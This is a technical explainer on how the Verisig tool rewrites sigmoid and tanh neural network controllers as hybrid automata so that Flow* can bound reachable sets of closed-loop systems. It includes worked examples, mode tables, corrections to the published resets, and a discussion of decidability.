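# Encoding sigmoid and tanh neural networks as hybrid systems for closed-loop verification

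## Background: proving a neural network controller safe in its closed loop

A neural network controller is a trained network that takes in measurements of a physical system, such as a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and outputs a command to control it, such as an acceleration. Engineers usually test such a controller by simulation, but each simulation covers only one starting state, and a small change in a network's input can sharply change its output. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that the system behaves as required from every starting state in a given range. Verisig, a tool that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania published in 2019, produces such proofs for networks whose neurons use one of two smooth functions, the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). It rewrites the network as differential equations with discrete switches, combines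 these with the equations of the physical system, and bounds the states that the combined system can reach.

### The loop and the questions about it

The physical system being controlled is called the plant. Its state $x$ lists the quantities that determine its future motion, such as positions, speeds and angles, and changes according to a differential equation $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$, where $u$ is the control input. The plant and controller form a closed loop. The state determines a measurement $y = g(x)$, the network $h$ turns the measurement into a control input $u = h(y)$, and the input changes the state.

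A digital controller does not do this continuously. Under sampled control the network runs once every $T$ seconds, and the plant receives the same input until the next run. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Verisig 2.0* (2021), write this as

$$u(t) = h(y(t_k)) \quad \text{for } t \in [t_k, t_k + T), \qquad t_k = kT, \quad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

The controller therefore cannot correct the plant's motion between samples. The period $T$ varies with the task. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of verification tools, with benchmarks in which $T$ is 0.05 seconds for a pendulum and 1 second for a docking spacecraft.

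The controllers here are feedforward networks, in which numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019), in *Verisig*, define such a network with $L$ layers as the composition

$$h(y) = h_L \circ h_{L-1} \circ \dots \circ h_1(y), \qquad h_i(y) = a(W_i y + b_i).$$

Each neuron in a layer forms a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation $z$. The neuron then applies a nonlinear activation function $a$ to it, and for Verisig this is one of

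$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad \tanh(z) = \frac{e^{z} - e^{-z}}{e^{z} + e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at $z = 0$; tanh has the same shape, stretched to run from −1 to 1. The last layer is usually linear so that the control input can take values outside these ranges. Verification starts after training has ended, so every weight in the matrices $W_i$ and every bias in the vectors $b_i$ is a known constant, and $h$ is deterministic. Verification is difficult because $h$ nests many nonlinear functions and is applied repeatedly to a plant whose state keeps changing.

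Given a set $X_0$ of permitted starting states, the reachable set at time $t$ contains every state the system can be in at that time. To prove safety, one shows that the reachable sets stay clear of some unsafe region. A goal-reaching requirement holds if every trajectory starting in $X_0$ arrives in a target region by a deadline. Both requirements fit the form "if $x(0) \in X_0$, then $x(t)$ has property $\psi$", and in practice tools check them up to a fixed time horizon.

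One example is the adaptive cruise control benchmark in the report by Sasaki and colleagues. A car follows another at about 30 metres per second, with an initial gap of anywhere from 79 to 100 metres. The car in front suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above a safe distance of 10 metres plus the distance the follower would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, which is about 52 metres at the start. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so a proof has to track a continuous range of states through 50 evaluations of the network and the motion of both cars in between.

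### Why a proof about the network alone does not settle the matter

Much of the early work on network verification checked whether a single evaluation of a network, for any input in a given range, produces outputs that satisfy a given condition. A popular test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, that replaced a large lookup table with 45 small networks. One well-known condition requires the system to command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This constrains only one advisory, but whether two aircraft collide also depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and on every later advisory.

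Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the full loop. They made assumptions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They searched backwards from collision states, using a simplified version of the system that rounds the state to a grid before running the networks, and then replayed the resulting collision paths on the original networks. This search found real near mid-air collisions, usually in under a minute. In one, the aircraft is moving away from the intruder's path when the system commands a turn back into it. Random simulation was much less effective. For encounters in which the aircraft also approach each other vertically, batches of 1.5 million simulated flights contained an average of 0.07 collisions.

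Ivanov and colleagues remark in the Verisig 2.0 paper that it is unclear, in general, what stronger condition on the network would guarantee that the closed loop is safe. This is because whether an output is acceptable in a given state depends on what the same network outputs at the following samples, so the condition would already have to establish whether the closed loop is safe.

The other obvious approach was to add the plant to the problem given to existing solvers. Reluplex (Katz and colleagues, 2017) and the method of Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2018) both handle networks with the ReLU activation, $\max(0, z)$. Each ReLU neuron either outputs 0 (when $z \le 0$) or passes $z$ through unchanged (when $z \ge 0$), so the network amounts to a large but finite collection of linear cases. Two kinds of solver are good at searching such collections: satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers,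 which combine logical case distinctions with arithmetic, and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) optimisers, which represent each case distinction by an integer variable. According to the original Verisig paper by Ivanov and colleagues, these tools could handle several layers of a few hundred neurons each.

A typical plant has no such finite description. The position of a car changes at the rate $v \cos\theta$, its speed multiplied by the cosine of its heading, and the solver needs the solution of that differential equation over time. Linear plants that advance in discrete steps fit the solvers' format, but few vehicles are like that. Ivanov and colleagues also considered approximating the plant with a second ReLU network and passing both networks to the solver. They objected that nobody knows how a property proved for the approximation relates to the actual plant. Verisig instead expresses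 the network as differential equations, like the plant. In the same year, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) also based their analysis on the differential equations of a continuous-time plant, but treated the network differently.

### Overapproximation, and what "unknown" means

Exact reachable sets for closed loops cannot be computed in general. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that no algorithm answers the reachability question for every loop with a ReLU controller, even when the plant simply takes the control input as its next state. Practical tools instead compute an overapproximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and is usually larger.

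If the larger set avoids the unsafe region, the true set inside it does too, and the tool can report "verified". For a goal-reaching question, the larger set must lie entirely within the goal region. If the larger set touches the unsafe region, the overlap may consist only of states that the system never visits, so the tool reports "unknown". Showing that a system is unsafe requires an actual trajectory that breaks the requirement, and tools that can produce one report "falsified".

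An answer of "unknown" therefore means that the approximation was too coarse, and is not evidence that the system is unsafe. For the 2026 spacecraft docking benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues report that the simulations look stable, but the reachable set computed by CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, grows so large over the 40-second manoeuvre that the answer is "unknown". The Verisig 2.0 paper gives a clearer example. Ivanov and colleagues ran several tools on a small two-variable plant controlled by a sigmoid network with two layers of 20 neurons. The earlier version of Verisig returned "unknown", while the new version proved the property in 40 seconds for the same network and starting states.

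A safety proof applies only to the model, meaning the equations that somebody wrote down for the plant and its sensors. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained controllers to steer a small racing car through a hallway using LiDAR (laser distance measurements), checked them with Verisig, and then drove the real car. One verified controller got through the hallway safely in 9 of 10 runs with the reflective surfaces covered. With the surfaces uncovered, it succeeded in 0 of 10. A controller from the same training algorithm that Verisig had failed to verify succeeded in 8 of 10. The model assumed that each laser ray returns the distance to a wall, but a reflected ray looks like open space, so the proof did not cover the conditions under which the first controller crashed. The proofs still have some value for the real car. A second training algorithm produced six controllers,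 five of which Verisig verified, and all six were safe in 9 of 10 runs in the uncovered hallway.

### Interval arithmetic and the loss of dependency

The simplest way to overapproximate is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by a range and each operation by a rule on ranges:

$$[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c,\; b + d], \qquad [a, b] - [c, d] = [a - d,\; b - c].$$

The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. The resulting intervals always contain the true values, but they can be much wider than necessary because the rules treat each occurrence of a variable as a separate quantity. For example, if $x \in [0, 1]$, then $x - x$ is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives $[0 - 1,\; 1 - 0] = [-1, 1]$.

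In a feedback loop this loss is especially harmful, since the control input depends on the very state that it corrects. Consider a plant $\dot{x} = u$ with the controller $u = -x$ and a period of $T = 0.5$. From one sample to the next the state changes by

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.5\,x_k,$$

so it halves each time. Starting from $[0, 1]$, the true reachable set after one period is $[0, 0.5]$. Interval arithmetic gives $[0, 1] - [0, 0.5] = [-0.5, 1]$, which is wider than the set at the start. Every further period multiplies the width by 1.5. After ten periods the true set has shrunk to roughly $[0, 0.001]$ and the computed interval is about 58 wide. The system could hardly be more stable, and for almost any safety requirement the tool would have to answer "unknown".

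More refined tools have the same problem if they treat the plant and network separately. The abstract of *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* describes how converting between a set representation suited to the plant and one suited to the network loses dependency information in each control cycle, until the accumulated error makes the result useless. Flow\*, the program Verisig relies on, keeps much of the dependency information by using Taylor models (a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error). It still suffers from the wrapping effect, the error that builds up from repeatedly enclosing a set in a simpler shape.

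### Hybrid automata

The input to Flow\* is a hybrid automaton, a standard model for systems that both evolve continuously and switch between modes. It has a finite set of modes and a set of continuous variables. Each mode has a flow, which is the differential equation the variables obey in that mode, and an invariant, which is a condition that must hold while the system stays there. Jumps connect the modes. Each jump has a guard, which is the condition under which the system may take it, and can also have a reset, which assigns new values to variables when the jump occurs.

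A thermostat with two modes has all of these parts. Let $x$ be the room's temperature in degrees Celsius and $c$ a clock that counts the hours since the heater last switched.

| | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | $\dot{x} = -0.1\,(x - 10)$, $\dot{c} = 1$ | $\dot{x} = -0.1\,(x - 30)$, $\dot{c} = 1$ |
| Invariant | $x \ge 18$ | $x \le 22$ |
| Guard of the jump to the other mode | $x \le 19$ | $x \ge 21$ |
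| Reset at that jump | $c := 0$, $x$ unchanged | $c := 0$, $x$ unchanged |

With the heater off, the room cools towards 10 degrees. The guard permits a jump to the other mode once the temperature falls to 19, and the invariant forces one at 18. The switch can happen anywhere in between. Suppose the room starts in the "off" mode at any temperature between 20 and 21 degrees. The earliest possible switch comes after 1.05 hours and the latest after 3.18 hours. Between those times, some trajectories are heating while others may still be cooling, so the reachable set has a part in each mode and a tool must follow both.

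A sampled controller fits the same scheme if a clock $c$ runs alongside the plant, a guard $c = T$ triggers the controller, and a reset returns the clock to zero and gives $u$ its new value. The network itself must also be expressed in modes, flows and resets, which is possible because the sigmoid solves a simple differential equation.

Verisig has three versions. The original, presented in April 2019, integrates the neurons' differential equations in Flow\*. *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) describes the second, Taylor-model Verisig, which replaces that integration with a polynomial approximation of each neuron. The paper went online in December 2020, in a journal issue dated January 2021. *Verisig 2.0* (July 2021) added parallel execution and techniques that slow the growth of the error.

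## Rewriting the network and the plant as one hybrid automaton

Verisig encodes a network as a hybrid automaton by describing each neuron with a differential equation and using resets to compute the weighted sums passed from one layer to the next. The differential equation exists because the sigmoid's slope at any point depends only on its value there. Both steps are exact, so the automaton produces the same outputs as the network.

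### A differential equation for one neuron

The derivative of the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is

$$\sigma'(z) = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1 + e^{-z})^2} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} \cdot \frac{e^{-z}}{1 + e^{-z}} = \sigma(z)\,(1 - \sigma(z)),$$

because the right-hand fraction in the product equals $1 - \sigma(z)$. Wherever the sigmoid has the value 0.5, its slope is 0.25, and wherever it has the value 0.9, its slope is 0.09. The exponential has dropped out, leaving a quadratic polynomial in $\sigma$.

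This derivative is with respect to the pre-activation $z$, but the flows of a hybrid automaton are derivatives with respect to time. If $z$ itself were used as time, each neuron would start from $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and stop at time $z$. A neuron with pre-activation 2 would then run for 2 units and its neighbour with pre-activation 0.3 for 0.3 units, and a neuron with a negative pre-activation would have to run backwards. The stopping time would also be uncertain whenever the pre-activation is only known to lie in a range.

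In the original Verisig paper, Ivanov and colleagues avoid this with a proxy function that multiplies the pre-activation by an artificial time $t$:

$$g(t, z) = \sigma(tz) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-tz}}.$$

(This $g$ is unrelated to the measurement function in $y = g(x)$.) At $t = 0$ the proxy function equals $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ for every $z$, and at $t = 1$ it equals $\sigma(z)$, the output of the neuron. By the chain rule, it obeys

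$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial t} = z\,\sigma'(tz) = z\,g\,(1 - g)$$

in between. All neurons now start at the same value and stop at the same time, and the pre-activation only sets how fast and in which direction they move. With $z = 2$, the proxy rises from 0.5 to 0.731 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.881 at $t = 1$. With $z = -1$ it falls to 0.378 and then 0.269, and with $z = 0$ it stays at 0.5.

The same construction works for tanh. Write $\tanh z = a/b$ with $a = e^z - e^{-z}$ and $b = e^z + e^{-z}$. Each of these is the derivative of the other, so the quotient rule gives

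$$\tanh'(z) = \frac{b \cdot b - a \cdot a}{b^2} = 1 - \tanh^2(z).$$

The proxy function $g(t, z) = \tanh(tz)$ therefore starts at 0, obeys

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial t} = z\,(1 - g^2),$$

and reaches $\tanh z$ at $t = 1$. Only the starting value and the polynomial differ from the sigmoid case. Other activation functions fit the scheme only if they solve a suitable differential equation of their own.

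### An artificial time and an exact result

The variable $t$ scales the neuron's pre-activation and does not represent physical time. At $t = 0.5$, for example, the proxy equals the output the neuron would have if its pre-activation were half as large. A real controller evaluates its sigmoids directly and never passes through these intermediate values, which have no bearing on safety. Ivanov and colleagues compute them only because a reachability tool constructs its sets by following a differential equation step by step.

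Solving the differential equation up to $t = 1$, however, gives exactly $\sigma(z)$. The right-hand side $z\,g\,(1-g)$ is a polynomial, so for each $z$ the equation has only one solution that starts at 0.5, and that solution is $\sigma(tz)$.

The same construction works when the pre-activation can lie anywhere in a set $Z$. The automaton then has $z$ as a second variable, which starts anywhere in $Z$ and stays constant ($\dot z = 0$), and the values that $g$ can take at $t = 1$ are exactly the image $\sigma(Z)$. Because $z$ is now a variable, the flow $z\,g\,(1-g)$ is cubic in the automaton's variables, although it is quadratic in $g$ for a fixed $z$.

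Methods that pass a sigmoid network to a MILP optimiser enclose the sigmoid between piecewise linear functions, as Ivanov and colleagues did for comparison in the journal paper of December 2020. This introduces error into the model before the optimiser starts. The differential-equation form models the network exactly, so all overapproximation comes from the program that bounds the reachable sets. However, that program must integrate an equation whose solution is already known in closed form. The 2019 paper lists as future work a representation that needs less computation and would avoid the integration, and Taylor-model Verisig later provided one.

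### One mode for each layer

A hidden layer with $N$ neurons needs $N$ copies of the proxy equation. Let the vector $p = (p_1, \dots, p_N)$ hold the proxies and the vector $z = (z_1, \dots, z_N)$ the pre-activations. (Ivanov and colleagues write $x^P$ for $p$ and $x^J$ for $z$.) While a layer is running, each $p_j$ moves from 0.5 to $\sigma(z_j)$ at a rate that depends only on $p_j$ and $z_j$, so the neurons in a layer do not affect each other during the flow.

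The next layer's pre-activations are weighted sums of all the proxies $p_j$. When the clock $t$ reaches 1, a reset computes these sums, then returns every proxy to 0.5 and the clock to 0 so that the next layer can run in the same variables. The pre-activations need their own variables because they depend on the previous layer's final proxy values, which the reset overwrites.

For a network with $L - 1$ hidden layers and a linear last layer with one output, the automaton has modes $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_L$. Its continuous variables are $p$, $z$, the clock $t$ and the output $u$. In the table, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

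| Mode | Purpose | Flow | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | holds the measurement | $\dot p = 0$, $\dot z = 0$, $\dot u = 0$, $\dot t = 1$ | $t \le 0$ |
| $q_i$, for $i = 1, \dots, L-1$ | evaluates hidden layer $i$ | $\dot p = z \odot p \odot (1 - p)$, $\dot z = 0$, $\dot u = 0$, $\dot t = 1$ | $t \le 1$ |
| $q_L$ | holds the output | $\dot p = 0$, $\dot z = 0$, $\dot u = 0$, $\dot t = 0$ | $t \le 0$ |

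The jumps run through the modes in order:

| Jump | Guard | Reset |
|---|---|---|
| $q_0 \to q_1$ | $t = 0$ | $z := W_1 p + b_1$, $p := 0.5$, $t := 0$ |
| $q_i \to q_{i+1}$, for $i = 1, \dots, L-2$ | $t = 1$ | $z := W_{i+1}\, p + b_{i+1}$, $p := 0.5$, $t := 0$ |
| $q_{L-1} \to q_L$ | $t = 1$ | $u := W_L\, p + b_L$, $t := 0$ |

All assignments in a reset happen at once, so $W_{i+1}\,p$ uses the values $p$ had before it was set back to 0.5. At the start, $p$ holds the measurement $y$, which can lie anywhere in the input set $I_y$, and every other variable is 0. The automaton spends no time in mode $q_0$, which exists only because the first weighted sum has to be applied to the measurement before any neuron can run.

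The published proposition states that the image of $I_y$ under the network $h$ is exactly the reachable set of $u$ in mode $q_L$. It assumes one output and equally wide layers for simplicity. A network with more outputs needs more $u$ variables. If the layers differ in width, $p$ and $z$ need as many entries as the widest layer has neurons, and $p$ also needs at least one entry per measurement.

For tanh neurons, the resets return $p$ to 0 instead of 0.5, and the flow becomes $\dot p = z \odot (1 - p \odot p)$. Each layer has its own mode, so one network can mix the two functions. Ivanov and colleagues add that the technique extends to convolutional, residual and recurrent networks. The extension to convolutional layers is straightforward because a convolution is a weighted sum in which many weights are equal or zero. A residual network also feeds the output of one layer into a much later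 one, so the automaton would need extra variables to store that output until then.

### Two corrections to the printed resets

The resets in Ivanov and colleagues' 2019 paper differ from these in two places. For the jump from $q_i$ to $q_{i+1}$, where $i$ runs from 0 to $L - 2$, the paper gives $z := W_i\,p + b_i$. The jump into the first hidden layer would then use a matrix $W_0$, which does not exist, and no jump would use $W_{L-1}$, the weights of the last hidden layer. The reset should be $z := W_{i+1}\,p + b_{i+1}$, because the pre-activations in $q_{i+1}$ belong to layer $i + 1$.

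The other difference is that the printed reset for the jump into $q_L$ assigns a value to $u$ but leaves the clock $t$ unchanged. At that moment $t = 1$, but the invariant of $q_L$ requires $t \le 0$. The same paper defines a hybrid system so that a reset must land inside the invariant of the new mode. Read literally, the automaton can therefore never enter $q_L$, and the reachable set of $u$ there is empty. Adding $t := 0$ to the reset fixes this. Dropping the invariant of $q_L$ would also work, since nothing changes in that mode.

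The same resets appear in Ivanov and colleagues' preprint of November 2018 and in the journal paper. The printed proof makes sense only with the intended indices, so both are probably notational slips that don't affect the tool. But anyone who programs the automaton from the printed proposition will encounter them.

The conference paper does tighten one other statement from the preprint, which describes $h(x_0)$ as the only state the automaton can reach from $x_0$. The conference paper restricts this to the last mode, which is correct because the automaton passes through many other states before it gets there.

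### Why the automaton and the network agree

The proof shows, layer by layer, that when the automaton leaves mode $q_i$, the proxies hold the output of the first $i$ layers.

Let $y$ be any measurement in $I_y$. The proxies hold $y$ in $q_0$, so the jump to $q_1$ sets $z = W_1 y + b_1$, the pre-activations of the first hidden layer. Each proxy then follows $\sigma(t z_j)$ and reaches $\sigma(z_j)$ at $t = 1$, so $p = h_1(y)$ at the end of $q_1$.

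Suppose $p = h_i \circ \dots \circ h_1(y)$ at the end of mode $q_i$ for some $i \le L - 2$. The next jump sets $z = W_{i+1}\,p + b_{i+1}$, and by the same argument the proxies equal $h_{i+1} \circ h_i \circ \dots \circ h_1(y)$ at the end of mode $q_{i+1}$. By induction, the corresponding equality holds for every mode up to $q_{L-1}$. The final jump applies the linear last layer and gives $u = h_L \circ \dots \circ h_1(y) = h(y)$.

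The word "exactly" in the proposition also means that the automaton can have no other behavior. The thermostat in the background section could switch anywhere within a range, but here the guard $t = 1$ prevents an earlier jump and the invariant $t \le 1$ prevents a later one. Each measurement therefore leads to a single trajectory and a single value of $u$, so the outputs that appear in $q_L$ are exactly those of the network.

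### A small network, traced through its modes

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the construction with a network that has two inputs, one hidden layer of two sigmoid neurons, and a linear output. The inputs lie in $y_1 \in [2, 3]$ and $y_2 \in [1, 2]$. The pre-activations and the output are

$$z_1 = 0.3\,y_1 + 0.2\,y_2 + 0.1, \qquad z_2 = 0.1\,y_1 + 0.5\,y_2 + 0.2, \qquad u = 3\,\sigma(z_1) + 5\,\sigma(z_2).$$

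With $L = 2$ layers, the automaton has three modes. The table shows two of its trajectories, one from the smallest inputs and one from the largest.

| Moment | From $y = (2, 1)$ | From $y = (3, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| In $q_0$, $t = 0$ | $p = (2, 1)$, $z = (0, 0)$, $u = 0$ | $p = (3, 2)$, $z = (0, 0)$, $u = 0$ |
| On entering $q_1$, $t = 0$ | $z = (0.9, 0.9)$, $p = (0.5, 0.5)$ | $z = (1.4, 1.5)$, $p = (0.5, 0.5)$ |
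| Halfway through $q_1$, $t = 0.5$ | $p = (0.611, 0.611)$ | $p = (0.668, 0.679)$ |
| At the end of $q_1$, $t = 1$ | $p = (0.711, 0.711)$ | $p = (0.802, 0.818)$ |
| In $q_2$, $t = 0$ | $u = 5.69$ | $u = 6.49$ |

In $q_1$ the flows are $\dot p_1 = z_1\,p_1\,(1 - p_1)$ and $\dot p_2 = z_2\,p_2\,(1 - p_2)$, and the jump to $q_2$ sets $u := 3 p_1 + 5 p_2$ and $t := 0$. All the weights are positive and the sigmoid is increasing, so $u$ increases with each input. Its reachable set in $q_2$ is the interval from about 5.69, at the smallest inputs, to about 6.49, at the largest.

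Positive weights make this example unusually easy. Suppose the output were $u = 3\,\sigma(z_1) - 5\,\sigma(z_2)$ instead. Its minimum would be about −1.76, at $y = (2, 2)$, and its maximum about −1.35, at $y = (3, 1)$. If we used only the separate ranges $z_1 \in [0.9, 1.4]$ and $z_2 \in [0.9, 1.5]$, we would combine the lowest $z_1$ with the highest $z_2$ for the lower bound, and the highest $z_1$ with the lowest $z_2$ for the upper bound, which gives −1.96 to −1.15. That interval is about twice as wide as the true one because no input produces those combinations.

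The exact automaton excludes them. On entering $q_1$, the pair $(z_1, z_2)$ can lie anywhere in a parallelogram with corners $(0.9, 0.9)$, $(1.2, 1.0)$, $(1.4, 1.5)$ and $(1.1, 1.4)$. The parallelogram covers less than half of the rectangle formed by the separate ranges of $z_1$ and $z_2$. How closely the computed set matches this parallelogram depends on the program that computes the reachable sets.

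### Joining the network to the plant

The closed-loop automaton contains all the modes and variables of both the plant and the network. In a plant mode, the plant's state $x$ evolves according to $\dot x = f(x, u)$ while the network's variables stay constant. In a network mode, the network computes while the plant's variables stay constant.

This requires two clocks. In the journal paper, Ivanov and colleagues call them $t_{NN}$, the artificial time inside the network, and $t_{Plant}$, the physical time. The physical clock does not advance in the network modes. The loop then works like this:

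1. In the plant mode, $t_{Plant}$ runs until it reaches the sampling period $T$.
2. A jump leads to $q_0$ and copies the current measurement into $p$.
3. The automaton passes through $q_1, \dots, q_L$, with $t_{NN}$ running from 0 to 1 in each hidden layer, and leaves the new control input in $u$.
4. A jump leads back to the plant mode and returns $t_{Plant}$ to 0. The plant has the flow $\dot u = 0$ for the control input, so $u$ keeps its new value until the next sample.

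A controller that acts at time 0, as the definition of sampled control requires, starts this loop in $q_0$.

An example is the plant $\dot x = u$ with the controller $u = -\tanh x$, a period of $T = 0.5$ seconds and the starting state $x = 1$. The network has a single tanh neuron, so the combined automaton has one plant mode and three network modes.

| Mode | $t_{Plant}$ | $t_{NN}$ | $x$ | What happens |
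|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | $p$ holds the measurement, 1 |
| $q_1$ | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | $z = 1$, and $p$ rises from 0 to 0.762 |
| $q_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | $u$ takes the value −0.762 |
| Plant | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 1 to 0.619 | the state falls at a constant rate |
| $q_0$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.619 | $p$ holds the measurement, 0.619 |
| $q_1$ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.619 | $z = 0.619$, and $p$ rises from 0 to 0.551 |
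| $q_2$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.619 | $u$ takes the value −0.551 |
| Plant | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.619 to 0.344 | the state falls more slowly |

A tool that analyses this automaton integrates over 2 units of artificial time and 1 second of physical time. The total integration time therefore doesn't equal the physical time, so a requirement such as "reach the target within 10 seconds" has to refer to the plant's clock or to the number of samples.

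The single automaton also preserves the relation between the control input and the state that produced it. If the starting state can be anywhere in $[0, 1]$, every reachable pair $(x, u)$ after the network has run lies on the curve $u = -\tanh x$. Passing only the range of $u$ to a separate plant analysis would discard this relation, which is the loss of dependency described in the background section. The automaton includes the relation, but a tool that analyzes the automaton may still lose the dependency.

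### How Verisig builds the combined model

*Demo* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019), a two-page account of Verisig, describes the decisions that the construction leaves to the user. Verisig, which is written in Python, translates the trained network, the plant's hybrid automaton, the jumps that connect the two, and the property to prove into a single model file for Flow\*. The user can supply the network directly from Keras, a widely used toolkit for training networks, or as arrays of weights and biases.

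Verisig connects the plant to the network by adding two jumps to each plant mode, one into the network's first mode and one back from its last mode. Ivanov and colleagues call these "glue" transitions. The user supplies their guards and resets. The guards determine when the controller runs, and can depend on the clock for sampled control or on the plant's state for a controller that reacts to events. The resets can, for instance, rescale the measurements to the range used in training.

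If the plant has several modes, the guards on the return jumps must select the mode it was in before the network ran, because all these jumps start from the same mode $q_L$. This may require an extra variable that records the plant's mode. If the guards allowed several return jumps at once, the automaton would still include the true behaviour, so any safety proof would remain valid. But it would also include behaviour that the real system cannot show, which might prevent a proof.

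The plant also has to fit the format of Flow\*, which can be awkward. One of the first benchmarks was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to gather momentum to climb a hill. At each discrete step, the car's velocity changes by an amount that includes $\cos(3s)$, where $s$ is its position. Flow\* supports cosines in differential equations but not in discrete updates, so Ivanov and colleagues gave the plant an extra mode that computes the cosine through continuous dynamics. For example, a mode can hold $s$ fixed and let an auxiliary variable change from 0 at the rate $\cos(3s)$ for one unit of artificial time, after which the variable equals $\cos(3s)$. As with the same technique for the sigmoid, this gives Flow\* one more equation to integrate and more room for approximation error.

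The combined model is still idealised in that the controller responds instantly, because physical time does not advance while the network modes run. Ivanov and colleagues note this in a footnote of the journal paper, adding that a model with a realistic computing time would need a zero-order hold, which keeps a signal constant until a new value arrives. In the automaton, an extra variable would hold the network's result while the plant continued under the old control input for the length of the computation, and a reset would then copy the result into $u$. The published construction omits this, so its proofs apply to a controller whose computing time is negligible compared with the motion of the plant.

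### Counting modes and variables

Ivanov and colleagues give the automaton's size as $L + 1$ modes and $2N$ states for a network with $L$ layers and $N$ neurons per layer. This count excludes the clock and the output, so a network with one output has $2N + 2$ continuous variables.

For example, a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and a linear output has $L = 3$ layers, which gives four modes, $q_0$ to $q_3$. It has 34 variables: 16 proxies, 16 pre-activations, the clock and the output. A plant with one mode and two state variables adds these and the physical clock, for a total of 5 modes and 37 variables.

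The controller that Ivanov and colleagues trained for Mountain Car has these two hidden layers, but its output neuron applies tanh to keep the command between −1 and 1. The proposition covers only linear outputs. We can fit this network in by treating the tanh neuron as a third hidden layer, followed by a linear layer that passes its value on unchanged. This adds a mode in which a single proxy follows the tanh equation, but no variables.

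Depth mainly affects how many modes the automaton has, and width how many variables, because each layer reuses the variables of the previous one. A network with ten hidden layers of 16 neurons gives an automaton with 12 modes and 34 variables, while one with two hidden layers of 160 neurons gives 4 modes and 322 variables. A tool processes the modes one at a time but must handle all the variables of a mode together, and the running times reflect this difference.

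In 2019 Ivanov and colleagues judged that Flow\* could handle a few hundred variables, and therefore networks with up to a few hundred neurons per layer. PRECISE (2019), the Pennsylvania research centre where they developed Verisig, announced the tool's first public release that April and said it had already verified closed loops whose networks had tens of layers and hundreds of neurons per layer. The two closed-loop studies in the conference paper of the same month used much smaller networks, with two hidden layers of 16 and 20 neurons. For larger networks, with up to ten layers and 128 neurons per layer, the paper reports only how long it took to bound the output of the network by itself.

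## Whether the verification question can be decided exactly

Although the automaton reproduces the network exactly, nobody knows whether verification questions about sigmoid networks with several hidden layers are decidable. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if a single algorithm, however slow, answers each of them correctly after finitely many steps.

### Formulas with and without the exponential function

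Decidability results for networks come from translating the verification question into a formula of real arithmetic, which can use addition, subtraction, multiplication, the relation $<$, the constants 0 and 1, logical connectives such as "and" and "not", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Ivanov and colleagues give the examples $\exists x: x^2 - 2 = 0$, which is true, and $\forall x\,\forall y: xy > 0$, which is false. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every such statement. Its running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, but later algorithms need only doubly exponential time, as Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks*.

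ReLU networks can be expressed in this language because $s = \max(0, z)$ means "either $z > 0$ and $s = z$, or $z \le 0$ and $s = 0$", so their verification is decidable. The sigmoid, however, contains $e^{-z}$. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether real arithmetic stays decidable once formulas may contain the exponential function, and Bollig still lists the question as open.

Adding a function to a decidable theory can make it undecidable. Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023) point out in *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* that the sine has this effect. The sine is zero at regular intervals forever, so a formula can use its zeros to pick out the integers, and no algorithm decides all statements about integer arithmetic. The exponential function does not repeat in this way.

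The difficulty with the exponential function is exact equality. Suppose each input of a network lies in a closed interval, and we want to know whether the output $u$ ever exceeds a threshold $c$. A program that tries ever finer grids of rational inputs, computing the output more and more accurately, will find a violation if there is one. Hankala and colleagues prove a general version of this for "there exists" formulas that contain only strict inequalities. Meanwhile, a second program can cut the input set into ever smaller pieces and bound the output on each piece with interval arithmetic. If the maximum output is below $c$, this program will eventually prove it. Both programs run forever only if the maximum equals $c$ exactly, because however many digits agree, the next one might differ.

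### A sigmoid network as a formula

The small network in the previous section has a neuron with pre-activation $z_1 = 0.3\,y_1 + 0.2\,y_2 + 0.1$. If $s_1$ is the neuron's output, two constraints describe it:

$$10\,z_1 = 3\,y_1 + 2\,y_2 + 1, \qquad s_1\,(1 + \exp(-z_1)) = 1.$$

Multiplying by 10 leaves only integers, which a formula can build from 0 and 1. The other neuron gets constraints of the same form, and the output is $u = 3 s_1 + 5 s_2$. To ask whether $u$ can exceed 6.5, we ask whether any numbers satisfy all these constraints together with $2 \le y_1 \le 3$, $1 \le y_2 \le 2$ and $u > 6.5$. (They do not, because the maximum is about 6.494.)

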